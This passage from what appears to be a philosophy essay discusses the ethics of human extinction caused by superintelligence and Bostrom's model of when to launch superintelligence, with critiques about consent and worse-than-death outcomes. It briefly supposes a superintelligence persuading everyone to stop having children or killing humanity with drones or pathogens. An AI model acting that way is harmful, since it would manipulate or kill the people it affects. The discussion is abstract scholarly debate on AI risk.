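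This objection weakens the AI's authority more than its argument. If the AI presented good evidence that most lives were miserable, people would still have to answer that evidence, whoever designed the AI. Gloor argues separately, on practical grounds, that any plan for the future should have the broadest possible support and safeguards against catastrophic failure. Requiring broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism, but it is compatible with using AI to abolish suffering.

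### Three views of extinction by superintelligence

Torres considers two ways a superintelligence could end humanity. It could convince everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years, or it could kill everyone with drones or synthetic pathogens. Torres is sceptical that superintelligence will cause extinction but asks what would be bad about it if it did. The answer depends on whether people object to the process of going extinct, the state of being extinct, or both.

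| View | Everyone freely stops having children | Superintelligence kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if nobody suffers or dies early | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because of what the future would have contained | Bad for both reasons |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than humanity's continuing | Very bad while it happens, but the state that follows is better |

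The three views agree that while a catastrophe is still killing people, it is generally worse the more people it kills. They disagree about how the last person's death changes the outcome. Holders of an equivalence view think it adds only one more death. Holders of a further-loss view think it also brings the enormous loss of such things as future happiness, art or scientific knowledge. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think matters improve once nobody is left to suffer.

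Almost all pro-extinctionists condemn killing everyone, though Torres names a radical environmental group, the Gaia Liberation Front, as an exception. If a superintelligence could kill everyone instantly and without warning, an equivalence theorist's verdict might depend on whether death harms the person who dies, which Epicurus denied. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, says a slower extinction would bring extra suffering because people would know that nobody would survive them.

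These categories compare extinction with humanity's survival without specifying what kind of future would otherwise follow. A total utilitarian holds a further-loss view when the alternative is Mixed, but ranks Empty above Miserable. Someone who accepts the additive asymmetry has a pro-extinctionist ranking even when the alternative is Mixed.

The word "extinction" is also ambiguous when AI is involved. Torres notes that Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, humanity would survive if an intelligent AI killed every human and continued to exist. The resulting world might contain no conscious beings, billions of happy digital minds or billions of miserable ones. It would count as Empty only in the first case.

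### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people counted. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody ever builds superintelligence. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73 years, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, everyone's chance of dying each year falls permanently to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching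 increases life expectancy if and only if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the inequality would become (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67 per cent.

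Launching immediately and never launching are not the only options, since safety research may reduce the risk over time. But people continue to die during any delay. In Bostrom's basic timing model, each person has a yearly death rate of 0.025 before the launch. It is worth waiting as long as the fall in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the chance of dying first. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when it has dropped to

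(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + *r*).

If the risk is already at or below this level, the model favours launching immediately.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 5 years |

Waits are longest at middling rates of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and the work is soon done when it is very fast. In the second row, people would launch despite a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone. A 68 per cent chance of 1,400 years still gives them about 950 years on average, and further delay would shorten their life expectancy. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational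 gamble for humanity, and suggested that selfish actors would accept more risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

Bostrom makes smaller adjustments in his later models. People who care less about distant years of their lives, or who value each extra year less as their lives get longer, should usually prefer a later launch. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor generally favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to advance quickly once researchers can study the finished system, so many versions of the model favour a pause of months or a few years at that point. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

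### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom's "person-affecting" perspective is narrower than most theories with that name. He counts only existing people, and sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" considerations. Suppose a launch gave every present person 1,400 good years, and either Mixed or Miserable followed. His model would treat the two results as equally good. Horton, Podgorski and Pummer would not, because the miserable people would exist and could complain about having been created.

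The model leaves out future victims as well as future happy people, so it avoids the preference for Empty that the asymmetry seemed to imply. But it cannot show that a launch is acceptable to a theorist who cares about those victims. The omitted victims could also be a reason against delay, if present technology were already leading towards a degraded future that superintelligence could prevent.

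The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's focus on existing people and to how his model represents their interests. Many people care about their descendants and the survival of humanity, and few would accept a large risk of imminent death for a chance of living a thousand years. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom has "not a word about consent". He also worries that readers will treat the results as a case for developing AI quickly, though Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies.

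Bostrom replied to critics that he does not endorse the perspective as a complete view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying such parts separately is useful. This is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. That objection applies even if only existing people matter, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

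Another objection relies on a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give each survivor 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the inequality would favour the launch. Most people would find such a launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that the inequality shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing some people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. He thereby concedes that average life expectancy leaves out complaints that matter, including those of the people who die.

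Critics also pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. The model can include them by giving some years a negative value. Suppose a failed launch left everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a good year is good. If *y* is the probability of this outcome, the inequality becomes (1 − *y*) × 1,400 − *y* × 1,400 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. Each percentage point of risk now lowers the expected value by the equivalent of 28 good years instead of 14, because failure adds 1,400 bad years as well as losing 1,400 good ones.

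### Present people in the distant future

Some person-affecting theorists give little weight to the distant future because almost everyone in it will exist only as a result of present choices. These theorists count only people who will exist whatever we choose, and few such people seem likely to be alive a thousand years from now. Life extension would change this, since some people alive today might still be alive then.

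Bostrom made a similar argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that existing people had at least a 1 per cent chance of living long enough to benefit from the resources of space, and argued that the benefit could be so great that even this chance mattered enormously. A utilitarian who cared mainly about existing people would therefore have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but would also want technology to advance before those people died.

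The number of such people could also grow. If technology could copy a mind, and each copy counted as a continuation of the original person, today's population could become vast without anyone new coming to exist. Distant alien civilisations might contain long-lived people who will exist whatever happens on Earth. Both possibilities are speculative, and the first depends on a disputed theory of personal identity, but they mean that a person-affecting view need not limit concern to the next few decades.

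Life extension also removes the non-identity problem for anyone who is already alive. A woman alive today could live for centuries in either Oppressed or Free. If her welfare would be +2 in Oppressed and +6 in Free, she would have an ordinary complaint of strength 4 against the people who chose Oppressed. She would also have a complaint against anyone who killed her to prevent Oppressed, if her remaining life would be worth living.

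### A gamble between three futures

Suppose that advanced AI will lead to Empty with a probability of 20 per cent, Miserable with 10 per cent and Mixed with 70 per cent. These probabilities are only illustrative. Suppose also, for now, that present people fare equally well in all three.

Under the additive asymmetry, only lives below zero count, so the expected misery is 0.10 × 2,700 + 0.70 × 4 = 272.8. The table shows how this figure changes if people can replace one possible future with another, and gives expected total welfare for comparison.

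| Change | Expected misery | Expected total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 272.8 | 4,003 |
| Miserable becomes Empty | 2.8 | 4,193 |
| Empty becomes Mixed | 273.6 | 5,201 |
| Miserable becomes Mixed | 3.2 | 4,792 |

Turning Miserable into Empty removes almost all the expected misery, and turning Empty into Mixed adds 0.8 to it. On the additive asymmetry, preventing extinction by turning Empty into Mixed therefore makes the gamble slightly worse, even though 99.9 per cent of the people it brings into existence have good lives. A total utilitarian approves of both changes but considers turning Empty into Mixed about six times as valuable. Both theories favour turning Miserable into Mixed.

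The weighting based on McMahan's view gives welfare above zero a reduced weight, *w*. With such a weighting, turning Empty into Mixed becomes more valuable than turning Miserable into Empty once *w* exceeds about 0.21.

These comparisons make preventing extinction look better than it is by assuming that it always leads to Mixed. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, because survivors do not know which future they will get. In the original gamble, one in eight of the populated outcomes is Miserable. If the same odds applied to the futures that replaced Empty, expected misery would rise to 341.

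The populated futures contain about 4.7 units of expected happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who thinks one unit of suffering outweighs 4.7 units of happiness should therefore not want more tickets with these odds. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expected a ratio of a million to one in the real future. Althaus and Gloor think that ratio is far too high, though they agree that happiness will probably exceed suffering. They recommend reducing the number of very bad tickets and cooperating with people who work to prevent extinction.

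Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar recommendation from the ethics of imposing risks. He argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to extreme suffering without their consent when someone else receives a pure benefit, meaning one that reduces nothing bad. A driver may speed slightly to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally avoid raising the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. His argument is a strong objection to risking Miserable merely to create the happy people in Mixed. It is weaker when extinction would come through violence, since preventing it would also save billions of living people.

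The gamble has so far left out the people whom extinction would kill. Suppose the AI brings about Empty by killing 1,000 living people with the same prospects as the victims of Smart's weapon, whose complaints totaled 6,000 on Podgorski's measure. Adding these complaints to the expected misery gives 0.20 × 6,000 + 272.8 = 1,472.8 for the original gamble. Turning Miserable into Empty now raises the figure to 1,802.8, because killing becomes more likely, while turning Empty into Mixed lowers it to 273.6. Preventing extinction is now the better choice, even though the happiness of future people still counts for nothing.

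The result reverses again once Miserable contains more than about 2,200 people in the same proportions, because their misery then exceeds the complaints of the 1,000 people whom the AI would kill. A future that lasted many generations would easily pass that number. A theorist who adds complaints together would then have to prefer a massacre to Miserable, as in Koehler's council. Contractualists, who do not add complaints, can reject that conclusion because each person the AI killed would have a strong objection of her own.
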